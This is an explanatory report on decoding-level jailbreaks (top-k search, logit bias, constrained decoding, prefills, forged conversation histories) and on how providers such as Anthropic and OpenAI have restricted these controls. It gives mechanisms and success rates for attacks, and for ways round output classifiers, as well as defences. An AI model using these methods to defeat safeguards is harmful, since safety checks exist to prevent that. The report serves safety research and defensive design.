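Random sampling seldom produces improbable replies, so a model can pass a sampling test while harmful replies remain possible. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) describe a program that searches for those replies directly in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. It addresses what they call the "jailbreak oracle" problem, which is to determine whether a given model, request and decoding method allow a harmful reply that is not too improbable.

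The program first draws ten ordinary replies. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible continuations, using an AI judge's scores for partial replies to decide which branches to extend. It spends up to ten minutes on each request. A harmful reply counts only if it is at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical reply of the same length. The researchers report a discovery rate, the share of 128 harmful requests for which the program found such a reply.

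The discovery rate was 24% on Llama 3.1 8B with its default settings, which use top-p. Random sampling that processed the same number of tokens found harmful replies for 12% of the requests. When the researchers switched the model to top-k, the discovery rate exceeded 90% for every value of k they tried.

Their explanation matches the example. When a model is confident in its refusal, top-p may leave only refusal tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens however confident the model is, and some of those may lead away from refusal. A search can then follow a token that random sampling would almost never pick.

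The 90% result therefore shows that someone able to search for harmful replies could still find them. An attacker who runs the model can do this search, but someone who can only set k and read the replies is limited to random draws. The 90% is not the chance that a user who switches to top-k will get a harmful reply. In the example, top-k with two tokens leaves agreement at 1.8%, the same as in plain sampling. The likelihood threshold doesn't give this chance either, because it applies to one exact wording and not to all harmful replies together.

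For 30 of the 128 requests, the search failed under the default settings but succeeded under others. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training overfits to the defaults. But at least part of the pattern may arise simply because this model's defaults combine top-p with a fairly low temperature, which removes many improbable tokens whatever settings its developer used in training.

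Latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal states and train it to behave safely anyway, can evidently make even a model's improbable replies safer. When Lin and colleagues tested a model trained this way, their search found no harmful replies under its default settings and found them for only 2.3% of requests under top-k.

### Logit bias

A logit bias adds a chosen number $b_i$ to a token's score at every step:

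$$z'_i = z_i + b_i$$

This multiplies the odds of the token against any unbiased token by $e^{b_i}$. A bias of +6 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 403, raising them from 1:55 to about 7:1, a probability of 88%. Unlike temperature, a bias can change how tokens rank by probability, so with this bias even greedy decoding picks agreement.

A user can also lower the scores of tokens that begin refusals. *Strategic Deflection* describes a version of this, tested by Huang and colleagues, that penalized a list of words common in refusals. Real models can refuse in many ways, so such a list can miss some refusals. Suppose the model in the example has a second refusal token with a logit of 3. If the user bans only the first, the model still refuses 88% of the time. A longer list blocks more refusals, but words such as "cannot" also appear in ordinary answers, so a heavy penalty can damage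 the text the user wants.

A fixed bias is the same at every step, whatever the reply already contains. Someone who runs the model can do more. *Strategic Deflection* defines a logit manipulation attack as any function $A$ that takes the logits at step $t$, the request $x$ and the reply so far, and returns new logits:

$$z'_t = A(z_t, y_{<t}, x)$$

An attacker with this much control can intervene when the model starts to refuse partway through a reply, whereas a prefill acts only at the start. *Strategic Deflection* describes an earlier method, *Enforced Decoding*, which raised the scores of an agreeable opening and also replaced negative words with positive ones later in the reply. This worked better than the agreeable opening alone, which models sometimes followed with a refusal.

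Qi and colleagues trained models to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, but an attacker who controls every step of generation can suppress the later refusal as easily as the first. Blocking refusals doesn't guarantee a useful answer, though. The model may still produce evasive, harmless or incoherent text, which a check for refusal keywords would count as a successful attack.

Other researchers have changed the logits to look for hidden weaknesses. *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a tool that recovers harmful content whose scores safety training had lowered. It reduced the time needed to expose a vulnerability by 86% on average. Ratnakar (2026), in *The Geometry of Refusal*, compared a model's behavior under a safe system prompt and an unrestricted one, and used the difference to adjust its output probabilities. Combined with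 a forced opening, this sharply reduced refusals in tests across seven model families, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of the probability change. An attacker can also have a second model guide the choice of each token. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, class this approach with other attacks on the decoding process.

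### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If $V_G$ is the set of tokens that the format $G$ allows at a given step, each allowed token has the probability

$$P_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in V_G} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the example, suppose the format allows the agreement token but not the refusal token. Renormalizing then divides agreement's 1.8% by 1.8%, which raises its probability to 100%. This happens however likely refusal was originally, because the rule removes that option.

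A harmless format can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues asked models for malicious code and required the replies to follow the grammar of a programming language, a constraint programmers also use to prevent syntax errors. A refusal written as a normal sentence is not valid code, so the models could not produce one.

The team tested ten models on four sets of requests. The grammar raised the attack success rate by an average of more than 30 percentage points compared with unconstrained decoding. The rate averaged 82% on the models the team ran themselves, and it rose by an average of more than 40 points on models they reached through an API, including GPT-5. They counted an attack as successful if the code carried out any part of the malicious request, so the figures don't show how often the code would have worked as a finished tool.

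Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack works because developers have taught models to refuse almost entirely in natural language, so a model that can only write code has had little training in how to respond safely. To test a remedy, they trained models to prefer an ordinary refusal when one is possible, and harmless, unrelated code when it isn't. After this training, the success rate under the grammar constraint was lower than the original models' rate without any attack, and performance on ordinary coding tasks dropped only slightly. This supports their explanation, since the models behaved safely once they had learned a safe response that the format allowed.

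The safe response also has to be hard to exclude. Zhang and colleagues taught the model to respond with many different pieces of harmless code rather than a single fixed response, such as a refusal written as a code comment, because a stricter grammar could rule out a fixed response too. A grammar that excluded all the harmless code would also exclude much of what a malicious program needs.

How much a format weakens refusal depends on what output it allows. If a JSON schema includes a free-text field, the model can still write a refusal there, but it may be unable to refuse if the schema permits only a few fixed values.

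Users can also put content in the format itself. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) examines schemas that force chosen text into the reply, which gives the user much the same power as a prefill. It also describes attacks that split a harmful request between the prompt and the schema, so a filter that checks each separately may miss it.

The paper argues that safety training alone can't solve this once users can write the schema. Zhang and colleagues' success with training doesn't contradict that, because their grammar only removed the model's usual way of refusing and still let it write harmless code. When a schema dictates the harmful text itself, the model has no harmless alternative at that point, so a provider that accepts users' schemas also has to check their contents.

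## What hosted services withhold, and how they enforce it

Providers of hosted models can refuse any of these controls, but they have refused different ones, for different reasons. OpenAI declined to let developers prefill replies. Anthropic advertised prefilling as a feature, then withdrew it and several other controls during 2026. The main steps, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), were:

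| Date (2026) | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejects prefills |
| April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Rejects any temperature, top-k or top-p other than the default |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | Doesn't let users turn off reasoning |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Rejects forced tool calls; for new accounts, also rejects edits to the conversation that came before the model's reasoning |
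| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejects forced tool calls and requests to turn off reasoning |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Applies the conversation check to every account |

These rules apply to particular models, not to the whole service. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, which is older than the 4.6 models, still accepts prefills. Developers therefore lose the old controls gradually, as they move to newer models or Anthropic retires the older ones.

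Most of the enforcement is a simple check that the API makes before the model runs. A developer's program sends the API a list of messages and settings, and if the request contains anything the rules for that model exclude, the API returns an error instead of generating text.

### The opening text

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling. In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it called prefilling a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions, getting replies in JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. In January 2025 the company extended prefilling to requests that use tools. A later version of the guide excluded requests that use extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers.

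Since Claude 4.6, the API has checked the order of messages in a request. Each message is labeled as coming from the user or the assistant, and a prefill is an assistant message at the end of the list, so the API only has to read the last label. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported that Claude Opus 4.7, accessed through the cloud company Databricks, returned an error stating that the conversation "must end with a user message."

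This check doesn't depend on what the prefill contains, so an attacker can't get around it by choosing different words. For the same reason, it blocks a developer who only wants to start the reply with an opening bracket.

The rule covers only the final message, so a developer can still put invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this full-turn prefill, and describes partial-turn prefill, in which the model continues an incomplete reply, as more powerful. With full-turn prefill, the model still generates its whole reply, because the invented message is only part of the input. Anthropic continued to test full-turn prefill and found Opus 4.6 slightly less vulnerable to it than Opus 4.5.

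OpenAI prevents prefilling by always opening a new assistant message before the model generates anything, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*. A request can end with assistant text, but the model receives that text as a finished message and may continue it, repeat it or start again.

**Why OpenAI and Anthropic refuse prefills.** In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a company representative gave a safety reason for withholding prefilling. The representative wrote that OpenAI would like to offer it because it is so useful for prompt engineering, but that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training." The representative added that OpenAI was not withholding it to simplify the product for developers.

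Anthropic gives a different reason for removing prefilling. Its *Prompting best practices* says that models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that people used prefilling for no longer need it. It does not mention jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, the Chinese version of the launch page, lists alternatives to prefilling but gives no reason for its removal.

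Safety may still have been a motive, but the evidence is indirect. In the system card, Anthropic explains that its automated auditor, a model that tests other models for bad behavior, can still use partial-turn prefills on Opus 4.6. Anthropic tells the scoring model that behavior seen after such a prefill is not an opportunity for real-world misuse, because users can't do the same thing. So Anthropic recognized that the removal prevented a form of misuse and took this into account when it assessed the model, but that doesn't establish why it removed the feature.

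### Sampling parameters

Anthropic restricted sampling in steps. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 began rejecting requests that set both temperature and top-p. Models from Opus 4.7 onward have rejected any non-default value of temperature, top-k or top-p. In August 2026, Anthropic removed the three settings from the main functions of its Python library.

Anthropic does not explain in the release notes why it rejects these settings. It did explain an earlier change, in May 2025, when it lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use. Improving quality could therefore be one motive for controlling sampling.

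Watermarking could be another reason to fix the sampling settings. Anthropic adds a watermark to text from some of its models so that people can identify it as AI-generated. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts sampling parameters, text that a developer generates with non-default settings might not carry the watermark. Fixing the settings would prevent this, but Anthropic has not said that this is why it fixed them.

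OpenAI's rules vary more by model. Its API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that supported parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting when the request doesn't mention reasoning, but GPT-5.5 rejects it. The developer attributes this to the models' different default reasoning levels, and adds that more of OpenAI's reasoning models now accept temperature and top-p when the user turns reasoning off. If the developer is right, the restriction depends on whether the model reasons before answering, which looks more like a technical constraint than a defense against jailbreaks.

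Other providers have similar limits. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, doesn't let users of its hosted Kimi K2.6 change the temperature or top-p, or get more than one reply per request. The limit on replies does not prevent repeated sampling, because the user can send the request again.

An intermediary can hide a restriction from developers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the three sampling parameters on Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. This keeps old programs running, but a developer who sets the temperature to 0 may not realize the setting has no effect.

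### Logit bias and token probabilities

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, documents a logit bias of between −100 and 100 for each token. A bias of 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, while a bias of 100 multiplies them by about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. A bias of −100 therefore effectively bans a token, and a bias of 100 effectively forces the model to choose it. A researcher in the forum thread about continuing a reply pointed out that Anthropic's API has no equivalent setting.

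The best-known argument for restricting logit bias has nothing to do with harmful answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed how someone could use an API to copy part of a hosted model's weights. In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$, into one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $W$ is a table of weights with $l$ rows and $h$ columns. Since $h$ is smaller than $l$, the logits can't vary freely. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and $h$ is 4,000, at least one of any 4,001 lists of logits can be calculated exactly from the others. An attacker can therefore find $h$ by collecting lists until new ones stop adding information, and can also recover $W$ from the lists, up to a change of coordinates.

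APIs don't normally return complete lists of logits. They may report probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, but logit bias lets the attacker choose which tokens those are. If the attacker adds a bias $B$ to an unlikely token $i$, it appears in the report beside a more common token $r$. The two reported probabilities then satisfy

$$\ln p'_i - \ln p'_r = z_i + B - z_r$$

The attacker knows $B$ and can subtract it to get the original difference between the logits. Repeating this for every token recovers all the logits, up to a shared additive constant. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack.

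The simplest defense in the paper is to remove logit bias. This would take away a tool that other researchers had used to control what a model writes or to imitate the effect of further training. The paper also suggests replacing logit bias with a list of tokens the model may not produce, or changing the model so that $h$ appears larger than it is.

These defenses against model theft would not necessarily make jailbreaks harder. A list of banned tokens would make it harder to recover logits, but a user could still ban the tokens that begin a refusal. Disguising $h$ would leave logit bias unchanged. Of the three, only removing logit bias altogether would protect both the weights and the model's refusals.

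### Required formats and tool calls

While Anthropic was removing other controls, it gave developers more control over format. With structured outputs, a developer supplies a JSON schema, and Anthropic's software guarantees that the reply follows it. Anthropic released a test version in November 2025 and the full version on January 29, 2026, a week before it removed prefilling from Opus 4.6.

This is a form of constrained decoding, so a developer's schema can still prevent the model from writing a refusal. Rejecting prefills therefore doesn't remove all of the user's influence over the first tokens.

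Anthropic has restricted one kind of format control, the forced tool call. A tool call is a structured message that requests an action from the developer's software, such as a database search. Older models let developers force a call, which prevented the model from replying in ordinary text, but Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject requests that do this. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends letting the model choose whether to call a tool and requiring any call to follow the schema, which guarantees the format of a call but not that the model makes one.

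Anthropic does not explain the change there. One possible reason is that forced tool calls conflict with Opus 5.5's compulsory reasoning, because the reply to such a request starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5.5 also rejects forced calls, even though users can turn off its reasoning at the start of a reply.

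### Compulsory reasoning

Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned before answering only if the developer turned reasoning on. Opus 5 reasoned by default, and developers could turn it off except at the two highest levels of "effort," the setting that controls how much the model reasons. Developers can't turn it off on Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, also among Anthropic's newest models, still allow replies without reasoning first at the lower effort levels.

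"Always on" means only that the user can't disable reasoning. In the mode Opus 5.5 uses, the model can still answer a simple request directly, and the developer can lower the effort.

Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 suggests that control over reasoning matters for safety. The model was more likely to comply with harmful requests when the auditor turned off extended thinking or set the effort to low, though the system card doesn't give rates for either effect. If newer models behave the same way, compulsory reasoning stops users from raising compliance by turning thinking off, but they can still raise it by setting the effort to low. Reasoning also didn't guarantee a refusal. In one test, Opus 4.6 identified the product of a chemical synthesis as fentanyl in its reasoning and still gave detailed guidance.

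Anthropic has not presented compulsory reasoning as a defense against misuse. One practical reason to require it is that, with reasoning turned off, Opus 5 sometimes wrote a tool call into the text of its answer, where the developer's software would not run it.

### Encrypted reasoning

A model that continues a conversation often needs the reasoning from its earlier replies, especially after pausing for the result of a tool call. The API may not store the conversation between requests, so the developer's program may have to keep this reasoning and send it back. If the program could read or edit it, a user could give the model false reasoning, as Brůna and colleagues did with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

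Anthropic and OpenAI prevent this by encrypting the reasoning. With Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic began returning a readable summary along with the full reasoning, encrypted. Developers can store the encrypted block and send it back, but only Anthropic's servers can decrypt it for the model.

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes a cryptographer's tests of both companies' systems. Changing any of the encrypted data produced an error, but both companies accepted unmodified blocks in a different conversation, and even from a different account. OpenAI also accepted them across different models. The cryptographer concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

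Most of these transferred blocks had no visible effect. But in one test, the author took a block in which GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number and sent it to a new conversation on another account, where the model produced the same number unprompted. The author then tried to use transferred blocks to extract information the model had been told not to reveal, and mostly failed.

Anthropic told the author that it saw no security implications, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the result. The author still recommended tying each block to its own conversation and account, even without a demonstrated attack.

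**The conversation check.** Anthropic later introduced restrictions of this kind. On models with what it calls preserved thinking, the API checks that a developer sends each reasoning block back with the same conversation that produced it. The system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message must be unchanged. If the developer's program rewrites a user's question after the model has answered it, then sends the conversation back with the reasoning from the original question, the API returns an error.

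Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, so the model answers without seeing it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the technical guide to the feature, also explains that reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. The API drops blocks from other accounts without returning an error, and does the same when one model can't read another's reasoning.

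Anthropic says in its support article *Preserved thinking* that the check protects against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Distillers particularly want Claude's reasoning. A user could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it by editing the conversation before an encrypted block. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there.

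This is partly a safety argument, since Anthropic warns that a distilled model can gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards against misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. The danger it describes comes from the copied model, so preventing it is a different aim from making Claude itself refuse harmful requests. Tying blocks to accounts also helps protect privacy, because someone who obtains a leaked transcript can't use another account to recover the reasoning inside it.

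The check only prevents users from combining genuine reasoning with an altered history. A user can still remove all the reasoning blocks, rewrite the conversation and send it with invented assistant messages. The model will then answer without its earlier reasoning, but it will still read the invented messages.

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI also announced that GPT-6.2 would preserve reasoning differently when a developer edits the earlier part of a conversation. The announcement came eight days after the release of Fable 5.2, but it gives no reason for the change, so the timing is not evidence that OpenAI shares Anthropic's motive.

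### What developers and researchers lose

Developers had used prefills for several purposes, and Anthropic's suggested replacements work better for some than for others:

| Use of prefill | Anthropic's replacement | Difference for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting JSON or another fixed format | Structured outputs | Often an improvement, since the schema governs the whole reply |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction, with any remaining introduction cut afterward | The model may not follow the instruction |
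| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request | The model can still refuse |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A new user message that quotes the end of the reply | The model starts a new message and may repeat itself |
| Refreshing context in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's message, or a tool that supplies the context | The reminder no longer appears as the model's own words |

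Structured outputs replace prefilling well when a developer needs data in a known form, but they don't help a developer who wants the model to continue a paragraph from the middle of a sentence. The third use is the reason a provider can't easily keep the benefits of prefilling without the risk. A developer who overrides a mistaken refusal and an attacker who overrides a correct one use the same control, so the provider can't distinguish them by checking message order.

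The removal also broke existing programs. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given no transition period. ProAndMax published a tool that converts each prefill into an instruction telling the model how to start its reply. Old programs can then run again, but the model may not follow the instruction.

Some software accidentally sent conversations that ended with an assistant message. In *Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity described sessions with Claude that worked at first and then crashed. The crashes used up 130 credits and produced nothing useful. The user suspected that the tool sometimes put an assistant message last.

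The conversation check creates similar problems for programs that shorten old messages, insert temporary reminders or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers replacements for all three practices. Developers can also let the API drop the old reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can make the model generate many more tokens. However, leaving the conversation unchanged lets the API reuse earlier processing, which makes replies cheaper and faster.

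Even minor differences between models take work to manage. In *Model-specific API parameter errors*, a developer who wanted to run the same program with several OpenAI models complained that temperature and reasoning settings worked on some and caused errors on others.

Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make a model's replies more reproducible. This never guaranteed identical replies, but it made them much more consistent in Larsen's tests. On Claude models that accept only the default temperature of 1, researchers have to sample more replies to measure a refusal rate precisely, and they can't test how that rate changes with temperature.

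The restrictions also make some outside safety research impossible. The researcher in the forum thread about continuing a reply wanted to insert a few characters into a model's output and study what it wrote next. OpenAI's API would not continue from the inserted text, and Claude's API did not offer logit bias.

The greatest loss for safety research is the ability to measure how a model behaves after its response has started harmfully. Ordinary refusal rates don't measure this, and testing it directly requires a prefill, in which the researcher writes the start of the response. Anthropic kept prefills for its own auditor because they provide what the company calls modest additional value, but outside researchers can't use them through the public API for Opus 4.6.

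Anthropic reports how vulnerable Opus 4.6 is to full-turn prefill, but its scoring instructions exclude behavior after partial-turn prefill from many of the measures. Outside researchers therefore can't tell from those scores how much of the model's resistance to prefills comes from its training and how much depends on the API rejecting them.

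## What the restriction stops, and what it leaves open

### Why blocking a prefill works

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. If the server never puts the attacker's text there, the attack can't run, however weak the model's safety training is.

In the simplified example of a model with two possible openings, blocking the prefill cuts the original model's chance of harm from 90% to 2.8%. For the model trained to turn back after agreeing, it cuts the chance only from 5% to 1.1%. The restriction therefore helps most where refusal training is shallowest. But it doesn't change the weights, so the original model's chance of harm would return to 90% on any service that accepted the prefill.

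A model can become more vulnerable while the restriction stays in place. Anthropic's API has rejected prefills on new models since February 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, has the same weights as the public Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. In an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions per model, it was about as susceptible to invented assistant messages as the older Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Mythos 5 more readily continued text in which it appeared to be misbehaving on its own initiative. Anthropic considered this neither entirely new nor actively dangerous. Nothing in the system card suggests that removing prefills caused the change.

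### Asking for an opening instead of forcing it

A user who can't write the start of a reply can still ask the model to write it. Wei and colleagues call this prefix injection, and they propose that it works in two steps. The model first follows the instruction, because the instruction looks harmless and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions. It then continues from the phrase it has just written, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such a phrase. Leaving aside harm that follows some other opening, the chance of success is

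$$P(\text{harm}) \approx P(\text{model writes the opening}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{opening})$$

A prefill sets the first factor to 1, whereas with prefix injection the model can decline at that step. After a prefill, the model may still refuse later in its reply, but it can't remove the forced text, which remains part of its input for every later token.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried prefix injection on 32 harmful requests and labeled the replies by hand. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 22% of them, compared with 3% when the researchers sent the requests unchanged. It gave a harmful answer to 6% when they asked for a neutral greeting instead of an agreeable phrase, so the content of the opening mattered. Claude v1.3 refused every time. The study didn't test prefills, so it doesn't show how either model would have continued a reply that already began with the same words.

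Users can imitate other output-side controls in the prompt too. The same study tested an instruction to avoid words that are common in refusals, which resembles a negative logit bias, and an instruction to answer in JSON, which resembles constrained decoding:

| Control | Imitation in the prompt | Harmful answers, GPT-4 | Harmful answers, Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Request sent unchanged | 3% | 0% |
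| Prefill | Instruction to open with an agreeable phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Logit bias | Instruction to avoid refusal words | 25% | 16% |
| Constrained decoding | Instruction to answer in JSON | 34% | 9% |

Each imitation on its own worked on a minority of requests, but combinations worked much more often. The combination that worked best on GPT-4 also disguised the request. It succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on each model. These models are long out of date, but the attacks needed only a chat window, so no restriction on decoding would have stopped them.

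Some models give harmful replies even without an attack. Struppek and colleagues sent each harmful request 115 times to DeepSeek-R1 without a prefill, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Blocking prefills on that model would do little to stop a user who is willing to repeat a request many times.

### A security vendor's test

The most direct comparison of services that accept and reject prefills comes from Trend Micro, which sells a scanner that includes this attack. In April 2026, Do published results for 14 variants of the attack, with two goals: getting a model to write malicious code and getting it to reveal its system prompt. Do announces 11 models but gives results for ten:

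| Model | Service | Final assistant message | Successes in 420 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Accepted | 66 (15.7%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | Accepted | 35 (8.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | Trend Micro's own servers | Accepted | 14 (3.3%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Trend Micro's own servers | Accepted | 13 (3.1%) |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | Accepted | 6 (1.4%) |
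| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Trend Micro's own servers | Accepted | 3 (0.7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | Accepted | 2 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | Rejected | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AWS Bedrock | Rejected | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWS Bedrock | Rejected | 0 |

The three zeros confirm that the check works, but they don't measure the models' behavior, because the models never received the requests. All three come from system-level refusals, in which the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing at all. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes these from model-level refusals, in which the model itself generates text that declines.

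Other researchers have tested two of these models without the check. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis succeeded on 90% of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B by trying three prefills on each. Struppek and colleagues succeeded on more than 90% with DeepSeek-R1, using their most effective kind of prefill. Both groups used different requests and judges from Trend Micro's, so the exact size of the difference in success rates means little, but the models' own resistance does not explain the zero success rates in Trend Micro's tests.

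The low figures for the two GPT models are harder to interpret. A service can accept an assistant message at the end of a request but treat it as finished, as OpenAI's own API does, so the model still writes its own opening. According to Do, Trend Micro sent the messages through a proxy and Azure accepted them, but the models "may backtrack." He attributes GPT-4o-mini's 0.5% to strong safety training. The figure could equally mean that the model never received a true prefill, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

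There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Do gives no success rate for the same prompts without an attack, so some of the successes might have occurred anyway. He reports 30 prompts for each goal and 420 attempts per model, but 14 variants of 60 prompts would make 840, so it's unclear which variants ran on which prompts. Do also counts some mild results as successes. One example is a one-line script that only makes a web page display an alert, a standard demonstration of a security flaw. In another, the model revealed its real system prompt along with configuration settings it had made up.

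Do recommends that every service reject requests that end with an assistant message. He is right that the check is simple and that the attack can't get past it. But his claim that it "has no impact on normal usage" is too strong, because many developers used prefills to control formatting or continue interrupted replies.

### Invented conversations

In Trend Micro's test, most of the successes came from variants that both forced an opening and placed invented messages earlier in the conversation, in which the assistant had already agreed to answer anything. A check on the last message blocks these variants as Trend Micro ran them, but an attacker can get past the check by keeping the invented messages, dropping the forced opening and ending with a user message.

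Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) tested an attack of this kind in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*. They sent each model a fabricated conversation in which the assistant had discussed a sensitive subject and offered to say more, followed by a user message accepting the offer. They tried 11 tasks on 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with up to five attempts per task, and checked the results by hand. Only the two Llama 2 models resisted the attack on every task. When it worked on the other models, it usually did so on the first attempt.

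The tasks ranged widely in severity, from a recipe for a poison to a profanity-filled rant about inflation, and the paper doesn't report how often the models would have complied without the invented history. So the results show that the method works on many models, but not how much it increases compliance on each task.

The attack works because the server doesn't verify the history that the user's program sends. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes a version for users who can't edit the message list, in which a single user message contains text formatted to look like several turns. To block that version, a service also has to stop the model from treating markers in a user's text as real boundaries between turns.

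Russinovich and Salem suggest that the server could store every conversation, which would be expensive at scale. Alternatively, it could attach a cryptographic signature to the history and reject any history that has changed since. Anthropic's conversation check works similarly but protects only the model's reasoning. A signature on the entire history would also expose invented messages, but it would stop developers from shortening old messages or moving a conversation between models.

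An invented conversation changes only the model's input, so training can counter it in the same way as any other misleading prompt. Format constraints restrict the reply itself, so users can still rule out a refusal if a service rejects prefills but accepts their schemas or grammars.

### The same model on another service

A restriction protects only the services that apply it. According to Do, OpenAI's API blocked final assistant messages for GPT-4o, while Azure accepted them. Google's Vertex AI accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet but not for Claude Opus 4.6. AWS Bedrock rejected them for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, but the weights of both models are public, so other companies can host the models under different rules.

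An attacker needs only one service that accepts prefills. If nine of the ten companies offering a model reject them, the attacker can still use the tenth after a little searching. The nine still benefit because the attack can't run on their servers, but the overall amount of misuse may hardly change.

For a closed model, the developer can prevent this by building the rule into the model's interface on every platform that offers it. Anthropic seems to have done so, since its newer models returned the same kind of error on Vertex AI and Databricks as on its own API. Developers can't do this reliably for open-weight models, because a host can run the model without their cooperation. Even with a closed model, companies often put their own software between users and the API, and Do warns that each proxy or gateway is another place where the check can fail.

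Results from one service may therefore not hold on another. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measured how models respond to prompts about biological research, found far more refusals through Anthropic's API than through any other provider's, even after controlling for the type and risk of the task. Nearly all of those refusals carried the same policy code and fitted a few standard templates. The paper concludes that the difference is best attributed to the route of access rather than the model's weights.

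### Classifiers on the server

Blocking prefills restricts the form of a request, regardless of its content. Providers also run classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for harmful content. An output classifier checks the reply however the user obtained it, so it can catch harmful text produced through a clever prompt, an invented conversation or a restrictive schema.

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful replies. With the original model from the earlier example, an attacker who can use a prefill gets a harmful reply past the classifier in 90% × 5% = 4.5% of attempts. Without the prefill, the attacker succeeds in 2.8% × 5% = 0.14% of attempts. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 99% with the prefill and 13% without it. This calculation assumes that the two defenses fail independently, which is optimistic because a skilled attacker looks for a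 method that defeats both.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the company's previous design, in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read only the reply. Attackers had found two ways around it. Some scattered a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking input, such as code, and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model replace sensitive terms with harmless ones, so the reply looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

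These tricks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. This loss gives some protection, but the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The new design uses an "exchange classifier," which checks the prompt, then reads the reply alongside the prompt, in batches, as the model generates it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts to break the old system and 2 in 226,000 attempts to break the new one, about half the rate. A weakness counted as serious if one method got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

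Reading every reply with a second language model is expensive, so the final version works in two stages:

1. A probe checks every exchange. Like the probes that Kwon used, it is a simple calculation on the protected model's internal state, so it costs almost nothing to run.
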